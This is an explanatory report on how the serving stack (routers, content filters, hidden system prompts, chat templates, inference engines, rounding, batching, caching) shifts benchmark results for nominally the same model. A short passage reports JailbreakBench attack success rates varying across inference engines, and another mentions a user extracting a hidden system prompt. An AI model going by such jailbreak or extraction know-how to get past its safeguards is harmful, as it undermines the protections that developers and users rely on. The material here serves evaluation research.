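# How the Serving Stack Changes Results from the Same AI Model

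## What lies between a model's weights and the answer a researcher records?

A large language model is stored as *weights*, which are billions of numbers set during training. To produce an answer, software has to load the weights, put the question into the format used in training, choose each next word and send back the result. The *serving stack* is all the software, settings and hardware between a request and the recorded answer, except the weights. Two experiments that name the same model may use different serving stacks, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

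These differences can be very large. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test and changed only the maximum answer length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. A more plausible limit of 256 gave 51.55%, because it cut off 59.2% of the answers before they ended.

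Several parties can own parts of the stack. The *developer* is the company that trained the model. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets anyone download the weights. A *host*, often called an inference provider, runs open-weight models and sells access to them. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and people reach it through one of three *access surfaces*: a consumer app, the developer's API (an interface for programs), or a *cloud reseller*, a cloud company that sells access to another company's closed model on its own platform. An *endpoint* is an address where one host or developer answers requests for one named model. A *first-party endpoint* is one that the model's developer runs.

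### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher's script sends a model a question, some instructions, and a description of a tool the model may use.

**Router.** The script can send requests directly to a host or through a *request router* such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several hosts. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default picks a host at random for each request, with odds based on each host's measured price, speed and reliability. A hundred separate test questions can therefore go to several different hosts. A host may receive a request containing a parameter it doesn't support, which it will ignore, unless the researcher sets an option that excludes such hosts. The researcher can also restrict requests to one host and switch off fallbacks to others. Even then, the host's name may match more than one endpoint. The name "DeepInfra", for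 example, matches both the 8-bit and "turbo" endpoints that DeepInfra offers for the model Gemma 4 31B.

The ordinary response doesn't show how OpenRouter routed the request. To see the routing, a researcher must send an extra header, a feature that OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* labels experimental. The router may also shorten a long conversation before it reaches the model; OpenRouter's sample record shows one cut from 42 messages to 30. OpenRouter also keeps a separate record of each generation, which includes the host's name and any failed attempts.

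**Input filter.** A *content filter* is a separate classifier that blocks or alters inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the filters for Claude Fable 5, a closed model. Harmless work on computer security or biology can trigger them. When they block a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and possibly no content. The researcher can choose another Claude model to answer blocked requests, and the response then identifies the model that answered. After that happens once, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a single transcript may contain answers from two models.

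The **system prompt** is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, often unseen by the user. The researcher usually writes it, but the provider of a closed model may add a hidden one. In August 2025, Willison (2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, with no tools and no date in the request, and got the right date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. A later contributor to the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* posted what appears to be the hidden text for GPT-5.2, with default instructions on tone and a default verbosity of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. A user extracted that text and OpenAI did not publish it, so it deserves less trust than the date test, which anyone could repeat.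 The date alone can spoil some experiments, such as a simulation set on another day.

A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens. The *chat template* turns a list of messages into that sequence, adding control markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models descended from Mistral-7B that need different markers. One expects a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other expects a role marker at the start of every turn. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the template normally comes with the model's files, but the server's operator can supply a different one, as vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* explains.

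**Tokenization.** The server next cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. It is easy to add the start-of-text marker twice by mistake, once in the template and once in the tokenizer. vLLM can return the exact token numbers, so a researcher can check what went into the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among its "silent bugs" servers that drop the end of an overlong prompt without warning.

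**Inference engine and precision.** The *inference engine* is the program that runs the weights to produce text, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama. For each position, it scores every token in the vocabulary. Current models usually use 16-bit numbers. *Quantization* means storing or computing those numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, and hosts on OpenRouter go down to 4 bits. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the engine, with the same weights, shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

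**Sampling.** The engine now turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low $T$ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. In the limiting case, *temperature zero*, the model should always pick its most probable next token. If the script doesn't set the temperature, a default chosen by someone else applies. vLLM, for instance, takes its defaults from a configuration file in the model's repository unless the operator turns this off. The length limit also applies at this stage, and it affects models more when they write out their reasoning before answering. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept a 256-token limit, the reasoning used up the whole allowance and accuracy was 8.4%.

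The **tool-call parser** is the code that finds tool calls in the model's output and turns them into structured data. A *tool call* is a structured request, written by the model as text, to run an outside function such as a web search. Whoever starts the server picks the parser and can also pick a matching chat template, as the launch commands in vLLM's *Tool Calling* show. If the parser misses a call, the script receives ordinary text, and a researcher reading the log could conclude that the model never tried to use the tool.

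A content filter can also act on the answer. With Claude Fable 5, a refusal may arrive after the script has already received part of the text, and Anthropic advises discarding that part.

The last step is the researcher's own script, which logs and scores the answers and can change a result as much as any earlier step. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B answers with three different rules for finding the final number, and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. Refusals can also affect the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, by default scores a filter's refusal like any other output. The refusal typically gets a zero, the same score as a failure at the task. An optional setting makes Inspect raise an error instead.

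How much a researcher can control and see differs a good deal between the three usual situations. The table shows what is typical, but individual hosts and developers disclose more or less.

| Step | Weights on one's own machine | Open-weight model at a host | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | None | Router company, within the researcher's settings; visible on request | Developer or reseller; mostly hidden |
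| Input filter | None unless the researcher adds one | Host or router; often only a block is visible | Developer or reseller; often only a block is visible |
| System prompt | Researcher; visible | Researcher; any addition by the host is hidden | Researcher and developer; the developer's part is hidden |
| Chat template | Researcher; visible | Host; usually hidden, though the developer's version is public | Developer; hidden |
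| Tokenization | Researcher; visible | Host; usually only token counts are visible | Developer; usually only token counts are visible |
| Engine and precision | Researcher; visible | Host; precision sometimes has a label | Developer or reseller; hidden |
| Sampling | Researcher; visible | Researcher, but the host may ignore a setting | Researcher, within the developer's limits |
| Tool-call parser | Researcher; visible | Host; only the result is visible | Developer; only the result is visible |
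| Output filter | None unless the researcher adds one | Host or router; often only a block is visible | Developer or reseller; often only a block is visible |
| Logging | Researcher; visible | Researcher; visible | Researcher; visible |

### Why more runs do not help

Random noise is variation with no fixed direction from one run to the next. A *confound* is a second factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of noise but not of a confound.

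Suppose models A and B would each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly on the same stack. A researcher tests A on host 1 and B on host 2, which cuts long answers short and lowers B's score by five points. Each run uses 400 fresh questions. After one run, the expected scores are 80% and 75%, with a 95% margin of about ±5.8 points on the difference, so a careful researcher would draw no conclusion. After 25 runs, the margin shrinks to about ±1.2 points, and the five-point gap caused by host 2 now looks like excellent evidence that A is the better model.

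In symbols, with $a$ for a model's accuracy on the common stack, $h$ for what a host adds or takes away, and $\varepsilon$ for the noise,

$$\text{observed difference} = (a_A - a_B) + (h_1 - h_2) + \varepsilon.$$

The typical size of $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of questions $n$ grows, but the host term does not depend on $n$.

Running both models on one host improves the comparison, but the host's effect cancels only if it is the same for both models, which is not a safe assumption. Verma compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, one based on the written answer and one based on the probabilities of the answer letters after a chat template. The two methods' scores differed by 56.0 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma changed the scoring, not the host, but the result shows that one change to the pipeline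 can severely distort one model's score and barely affect another's. A router doesn't remove the problem either, because its random choices add noise and the mix of hosts that serves model A may still be better or worse on average than the mix that serves model B.

### The service object

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose a description of what a customer of a host actually uses. They call it a service object and write it as

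$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t).$$

- $v$ is the model variant, or the label of a checkpoint (one exact saved version of the weights).
- $p$ is the provider, that is, the host.
- $\pi$ is the protocol surface: the request formats that the endpoint accepts and how it behaves under them.
- $W$ is the effective context policy, which governs how much text the endpoint can handle at once.
- $C$ is the price schedule.
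- $L$ is the distribution of latency (the wait for an answer) and throughput (the speed of the text once it starts).
- $R$ is reliability, including how well a program can recover from errors.
- $t$ is the time of measurement.

Li and colleagues used data from October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a service that measures and routes requests to hosts. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the service. They found that most listed prices for popular models stayed within 5% of the developer's own, while speed and context length varied much more. Across 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's request format for a given model, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Some endpoints reported success but returned an empty body when a request had failed, so a script that doesn't check for this would save a blank answer.

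Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, and they say their results do not show this. They also did not verify that hosts offering the same model name ran the same weights. For an experiment on behaviour, the formula also leaves much implicit, because it has no symbols for precision, chat template, hidden prompt or sampling defaults. These are included in $p$ and $t$, but where a host has two endpoints for one model, as DeepInfra does for Gemma 4 31B, $p$ and $t$ together do not determine them.

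### The model and the deployed system

Whether to exclude the serving stack's effects depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know if safety training taught a model to refuse dangerous requests is studying the model, and must keep a classifier's refusals out of the count. But if the question is what help a member of the public can get from a product, the researcher is studying the deployed system, which includes the classifier and the hidden prompt. An experiment that bypassed them would overstate the danger. Results are misleading when a researcher measures the system and reports a finding about the model, or the reverse.

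Studying the model is the harder of the two, because nobody can observe weights without some stack around them. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) treats reported performance as depending jointly on the model, the prompt, the evaluation code and possibly the computing environment. A claim about the model itself therefore implies that the result would hold after a reasonable change of stack. A researcher can check this for an open-weight model by rerunning the test on a second stack. But outsiders testing a closed model can only compare endpoints whose inner workings other companies control, so each result describes a system reached through a particular interface on a particular date.

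## How much do results differ between hosts of the same open-weight model?

Anyone may serve an open-weight model, so researchers can compare scores for nominally the same model across hosts. Several groups have done this since August 2025. They found that most hosts usually score within a few points of one another, but a few score much lower. The low-scoring hosts vary with the model, the test and the date.

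### The gpt-oss-120b comparison of August 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts shortly after its release. It ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. It set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3% (28 of 30 problems), Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

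One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's median was one problem below the leaders' and Azure's was four below, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance over 32 runs. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure scored lower because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its customers were not using the original weights.

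By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%, and Amazon had fallen to 80.0%. Google Vertex had been added at 83.3%, and CompactifAI was no longer on the chart. The overall spread was much narrower than before only because CompactifAI was missing. The other hosts ranged from 80.0% to 93.3% on both dates.

The ranking of hosts also depended on the benchmark. ndurner notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that a different host came first on each of three benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis results. Amazon's endpoint trailed the leader by 6.3 points on science questions, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on following instructions.

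### Have hosts repaired these faults?

Launch faults may explain some of these differences, but not all of them. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* reports that differences between hosts peak when a model launches, because inference engines need patches for its new chat template, formats and parameters. However, results still differed between hosts of gpt-oss-120b a year after its launch.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host with a reference deployment, which the company runs itself using the official weights and the developer's serving instructions. The index reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference deployment's accuracy. It gives equal weight to tests of tool calls, hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents. On the tool-call test, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference.

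By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the Japanese version of its page on the model, listed overall figures for 14 endpoints. Seven were between 97% and 101% of the reference. The lowest were Google at 72% and Together AI at 77%. DeepInfra's two endpoints were at 84% and 97%.

Amazon, which had the lowest score on 20 August 2025, now had the highest at 101%. Together, which had tied for first place in 2025, was now second from last. These changes show that a researcher can't rely on an old ranking from a different task to choose a host. They don't prove that Together's service got worse, because the tests were different.

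Random variation is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as a host scoring 72%, although a host at 97% may well be indistinguishable from the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes repeating each test at least three times and computing a 95% confidence interval that accounts for variation in both the host's runs and the reference runs.

The index may still overstate how much hosts would differ in an ordinary experiment. Artificial Analysis chose questions that separate endpoints, and it let each endpoint use the longest output and highest reasoning mode it supports, so hosts with low output limits lose points. For the model GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Setting a short limit on every endpoint would remove some of this difference but cut off more answers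 overall. But for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error.

### OpenRouter's results for each host

OpenRouter runs two tests on the endpoints it sends customers' requests to. The first is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second is the airline part of τ²-Bench (also written TAU-Bench), in which the model acts as a support agent, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings.

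According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a task passes only if the final booking database matches the correct one and the model's messages contain certain required strings. In some tasks the right action is to change nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes them, and a host whose tool calls fail completely will still score well above zero. OpenRouter chose the test partly for this high floor, because it wants to measure differences between hosts rather than the ability of models.

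Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, recorded the scores of 32 hosts for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 7 September 2026. Each score is an average over 32 days. The table separates the main cluster from the four outliers, and the medians are calculated from Moustafa's figures.

| Host | GPQA Diamond | τ²-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (first-party endpoint) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
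| 27 other hosts in the main cluster, median | 87.9% | 74.9% |
| The same 27 hosts, range | 84.1–90.0% | 70.8–78.0% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |

The four outliers did not all do badly on the same tests. Sail Research scored nearly 20 points below DeepSeek on the science questions but had an ordinary score on the airline tasks, so a researcher who tested it only on the airline tasks would have missed the problem. DigitalOcean did badly on both.

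Sampling error can't explain the four low science scores. If two hosts have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each answers $n$ questions once, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For DeepSeek and Nebius, with 198 questions each, the standard error of the gap is 3.7 points. The observed gap, the smallest of the four, is 14.6 points, or almost four standard errors. The formula overstates the noise because both hosts answered the same questions and OpenRouter averages all the runs in the period.

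Much of the order within the main cluster could be noise. The airline scores of the 27 hosts have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and when OpenRouter repeats this test on a model, the results usually have a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points from run to run. A researcher therefore has little reason to prefer a host at 76% to one at 74%. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* similarly says that a large gap between hosts is a quick way to find a faulty endpoint, while small differences may mean nothing.

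DeepSeek's own lead on the airline tasks is probably real. Its score is 6.7 points above the mean of the 27 hosts, or about four times their standard deviation, and the other 31 hosts all scored lower. But a developer's own endpoint doesn't always score highest. In Moustafa's figures for GLM 5.3 Flash, the developer, Z.ai, scored 73.2% on the airline tasks, the second-lowest of 17 scores. Wafer scored highest, at 80.0%.

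DigitalOcean, which did poorly with DeepSeek's model, scored 89.6% on the science questions with GLM 5.3 Flash, above Z.ai's 87.0%. Sail Research was again far behind, at 50.7%. A host's results with one model are thus a weak guide to its results with another. Its declared precision is also a weak guide. Of the three lowest-scoring hosts in Moustafa's comparison, one declared 4 bits, one declared 8 bits and one didn't declare a precision.

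The September scores are averages over 32 days, starting about a week after DeepSeek released the model. They can't show when a fault occurred, and a host that had a bad launch and then fixed it would still have had a low score. Moustafa also checked whether hosts followed the reasoning-effort setting, by sending each one the same prompt at low, high and maximum effort, three times per setting, and counting the reasoning tokens. Most did, but Moustafa names DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice as exceptions. A year after Azure fixed this problem, other hosts seemed to have it with a different model. The test was small, and the fault can't be the sole cause of the low scores, because GMICloud scored a normal 89.0% on the science questions.

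Text benchmarks don't detect some differences between hosts. In July 2026, Moustafa sent three small images to every host of two vision models. DeepInfra's endpoint for Qwen3.5 122B misread a letter and called a red square blue, while four other hosts got everything right. MiniMax M3 at Venice and Together replied that there was no image, although the requests had succeeded. It named the wrong colour at every other host, including the first-party endpoint, so Moustafa reasonably attributed that error to the model.

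On 4 December 2026, OpenRouter's page for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 listed 18 hosts, and no single endpoint processed more than 19% of the tokens. The mix of hosts a researcher gets can depend on whether requests include tools. When they do, OpenRouter by default favours hosts with better speed, tool-call records and benchmark scores, which it re-evaluates about every five minutes. It routes requests without tools this way only if the researcher asks for it. An experiment that compares a model's behaviour with and without tools may therefore also compare two different mixes of hosts.

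### The size of the gap depends on the task

OpenRouter's board covers two tests. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on a wider range of tasks. Each request went through a router to one chosen host, with fallbacks switched off.

On a sentiment classification task, every host of every model got every item right. On multi-step mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B scored between 40% and 75% across 11 hosts, and Llama-3.1-8B between 56% and 85% across five, but every host of DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 100%. A somewhat degraded endpoint can still get everything right on a task that is easy for the model, so such a task may not reveal the degradation.

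These first tests were small, and He and colleagues warn that such tests detect large gaps more reliably than marginal ones, so they also ran standard benchmarks with 100 or 150 questions per host. Many hosts of the same model scored close to one another, but some differed sharply. One endpoint for Llama-3.3-70B scored nearly normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning, so a quick check with factual questions would not have revealed that it was unsuitable for an experiment on reasoning.

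Across the benchmark results, a host's price had almost no relationship to its accuracy (median correlation +0.05). More expensive hosts were consistently faster, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time.

He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. For each model and task, they looked for the cheapest host that was within five points of the most accurate one and available more than 90% of the time. That host changed in 4 of 17 cases by the second round and in 2 of 18 by the third. Most changes occurred because hosts became available, limited requests or left the market. A drop in quality was only occasionally the cause. In a separate 36-hour trial with 12 hosts, no host's quality collapsed. A host that passes a check will probably remain usable for a short experiment, but a study lasting weeks needs further checks.

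All these requests went through one router from one location, so He and colleagues can't say whether precision, software or something else caused a particular failure.

### Variance within and between hosts

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. A model on one host might score 80 out of 100 on the same test twice and still answer many of the questions differently. Such changes matter a lot when researchers use a model to label data, because each label becomes an observation in the study.

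Social scientists are often advised to use an open-weight model at temperature zero so that others can reproduce their labels. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested whether that is enough in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*. They asked eight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos and repeated every classification 100 times through OpenRouter, using 33 hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for a total of about a million classifications.

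On the hosted services, only 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature zero. The sentences may have been ambiguous, but something in the hosted services made the labels change.

The 26% figure may make the labels seem less consistent than they are, because one different label in 100 attempts is enough to exclude a sentence. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing an unusual label, only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of sentences would get the same label every time. In practice, the changes probably fall mostly on borderline sentences, so a study's overall conclusions could hold even if many of its individual labels changed.

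Routing between hosts was only part of the cause. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within hosts, meaning that the same host gave different labels to the same sentence. Variance measures how much a set of results differs from its own average, and it splits exactly into these two parts. Suppose an experiment classifies one sentence 100 times, half at host 1 and half at host 2, and records 1 for "left-wing" and 0 for any other label. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of "left-wing" labels at the two hosts and $\bar p$ is their average, then

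$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{(p_1-\bar p)^2+(p_2-\bar p)^2}{2}}_{\text{between hosts}}+\underbrace{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{2}}_{\text{within hosts}}.$$

Here are two invented cases:

| "Left-wing" at host 1 | "Left-wing" at host 2 | Total variance | Between hosts | Within hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

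In the top row, each host always returns the same label, but the two hosts' labels differ, so a researcher who uses only host 1 gets the same label every time. In the bottom row, each host's labels vary, and 96% of the variance is within hosts. Always using host 1 reduces the variance only from 0.24 to 0.21, and 30% of labels still differ from that host's most common one. Choosing one host would therefore have left most of the variance in the five models where within-host variance dominated.

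Results from a single host can vary because it runs different software on different machines, or because it processes requests in groups whose size affects how numbers are rounded. A host may also have several endpoints under one name, as DeepInfra does for gpt-oss-120b, in which case some of the variance within the host comes from differences between those endpoints.

The choice of host can matter even when the between-host share is small. In the bottom row of the table, that share is 4%, yet the model returns "left-wing" 70% of the time on host 1 and 50% on host 2. This 20-point gap is a confound, so more runs would not remove it. A study that used host 1 for one party's manifesto and host 2 for another's could therefore report an ideological difference that came from the hosts. Using one host for both manifestos avoids this error but doesn't make the individual labels reproducible.

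## Can the inference software alone change results?

The inference engine alone can change a benchmark score by several percentage points, and occasionally by more than ten. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr measured this in *The Silent Hyperparameter* by running the engines themselves and keeping everything else the same. Comparing hosts would not isolate the engine's effect, because hosts may also differ in hardware and precision.

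The researchers compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, GPQA Diamond for science, SimpleQA Verified for factual knowledge and LiveCodeBench for programming. Every engine ran the same 16-bit weights on an H100 GPU at temperature zero, one request at a time. The researchers applied the chat template themselves so each engine received the same prompt.

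DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning, scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference, 73.54% with LMDeploy and 61.87% with Ollama. Its scores with the other three engines were within 0.3 points of the reference. Each DeepSeek score was the same in all twelve repetitions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.23% with the reference and 74.30% with Ollama, but Qwen3 4B scored within 0.4 points of the reference on every engine.

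The accuracy scores also understate how often the answers differed. DeepSeek's final answers with Ollama differed from its answers with the reference engine on 27.37% of the GSM8K questions, while its accuracy differed by 16.6 points. Changing the engine usually didn't change the models' ranking, because their scores were far apart. But on GPQA, Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek by 2.5 points with the reference engine, and DeepSeek led by half a point with LMDeploy.

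### Defaults that a researcher can correct

Pape and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of an engine at a time. The largest effects came from two defaults unrelated to rounding.

Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the front of the finished prompt, even with the option that should send a prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score with Ollama by 8.34 points. Qwen3 4B's template uses no such token, so this fault didn't affect it.

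Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, 1.1 by default, which lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared. The usual formula divides a positive score by the penalty, so a score of 12.3 becomes about 11.2. This cuts the token's probability relative to an unpenalized token to about a third of what it was. That is a serious handicap in mathematics, where a correct solution has to repeat the same numbers and symbols.

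The table gives the effect of each change on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, in percentage points.

| Engine | Change | Type of cause | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Remove the extra start token | Default | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Ollama | Switch off the repetition penalty | Default | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| LMDeploy | Remove the extra start token | Default | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| LMDeploy | Break ties between tokens as the reference does | Numerical | +0.1 | −3.5 |
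| Ollama | Switch off prefix caching | Numerical | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| llama.cpp | Switch off prefix caching | Numerical | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| vLLM | Switch off prefix caching | Numerical | 0.0 | +0.5 |

Without the extra token, LMDeploy's GSM8K score rose to 78.24%, almost the reference score. The effects of the two corrections to Ollama add up to 19 points, more than the gap they should explain, so they probably overlap.

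The numerical causes didn't consistently raise or lower scores. The largest effect, 3.5 points on GPQA, was a net change of seven questions out of 198. That is enough to reverse a close ranking, but a researcher can't correct for these effects by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The defaults are easier to deal with, because a researcher who knows about them can set the penalty to 1.0 and check the tokens that reach the model. The tests used Ollama 0.13.5, and other versions may have different defaults.

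### The effect on jailbreaks

Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the attack success rate was 51.8% with vLLM and varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently across engines, and with vLLM they succeeded 2.0% of the time.

The researchers tested individual features only on GSM8K and GPQA, so the 8.9-point range could come from the defaults, numerical differences or both. The contrast between the models is easier to explain. A model that complies about half the time probably faces many prompts where a small disturbance can change whether it complies, while a model that almost always refuses faces few.

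*JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, had reported much smaller differences. For some models, attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3% between the host Together AI and a local machine, and the paper described randomness from GPU computations as usually negligible. The newer result shows that differences are not this small for every model. If a researcher tested two versions of a weakly defended model on different engines, a gap of several points could come from the engines rather than from safety training.

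### Rounding and near-ties

Matching every default still doesn't make two engines compute exactly the same scores, because computers round numbers. Many models use *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. The format therefore divides the range from one power of two to the next into $2^7 = 128$ equal steps. Between 8 and 16, the size of a step is

$$\frac{16-8}{128}=0.0625.$$

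Suppose two candidate tokens have exact scores of 12.30 and 12.31. The nearest values that bfloat16 can hold are 12.25, 12.3125 and 12.375, so both scores round to 12.3125. The engine should choose the second token, but it now has to break a tie. According to Pape and colleagues, the reference takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which of several parallel computations finishes first.

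Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half a step, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. A model's scores depend on a huge number of such sums, so two engines that add in different orders can produce slightly different scores.

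A small difference usually matters only if the two best tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{z_1-z_2},$$

so one step of 0.0625 changes the ratio by about 6%. Yuan and colleagues show the point at which two runs of the same question separated. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair implies a score difference of 0.125, or two steps in the range above, and in the second pair the difference has practically vanished.

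Once one run continues a sentence with "know" and the other with "have", the two runs have different inputs, because a model reads its own earlier output before choosing each new token. In a long piece of reasoning, this can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

### Batch size and hardware

The same engine on the same machine can also add numbers in a different order from one request to the next. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. A *kernel*, a GPU program for one operation such as multiplying matrices, often adapts to the batch size.

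*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The low-order digits of one user's result therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

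*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The kernels used to run a language model normally give repeatable results for a fixed batch, but the batch size changes with the load on the server. A popular explanation had been that parallel GPU computations finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result each time.

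The lab then asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

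Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can change a score. They ran four models in vLLM on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The prompts and weights stayed the same, and the temperature was zero. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on AIME 2024, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

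These effects are unusually large. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model writes very long answers in which many tokens could flip. On MATH500, a larger mathematics test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, the standard deviation on AIME was 1.71 points.

With 32-bit arithmetic, the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy didn't vary. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers diverged across set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The set-ups were the same at both precisions, so this difference supports rounding as the cause.

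### Prefix caching

An engine may also compute the same request differently because of what it processed earlier. For every token, a model computes intermediate numbers called keys and values. With *prefix caching*, the engine can reuse these numbers when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves a lot of computation for AI agents, whose software resends the whole conversation at every step.

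The reused numbers may differ slightly from freshly computed ones because the engine computed them one token at a time while the model was writing. A fresh calculation handles many tokens together and may add values in a different order.

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) tested the effect on 80 agent tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model uses tools in a simulated environment over about ten requests. The temperature was zero, and the server handled one request at a time, so batch size could not affect the results. With caching off, a second run reproduced every token in all ten combinations of engine, model and weight format.

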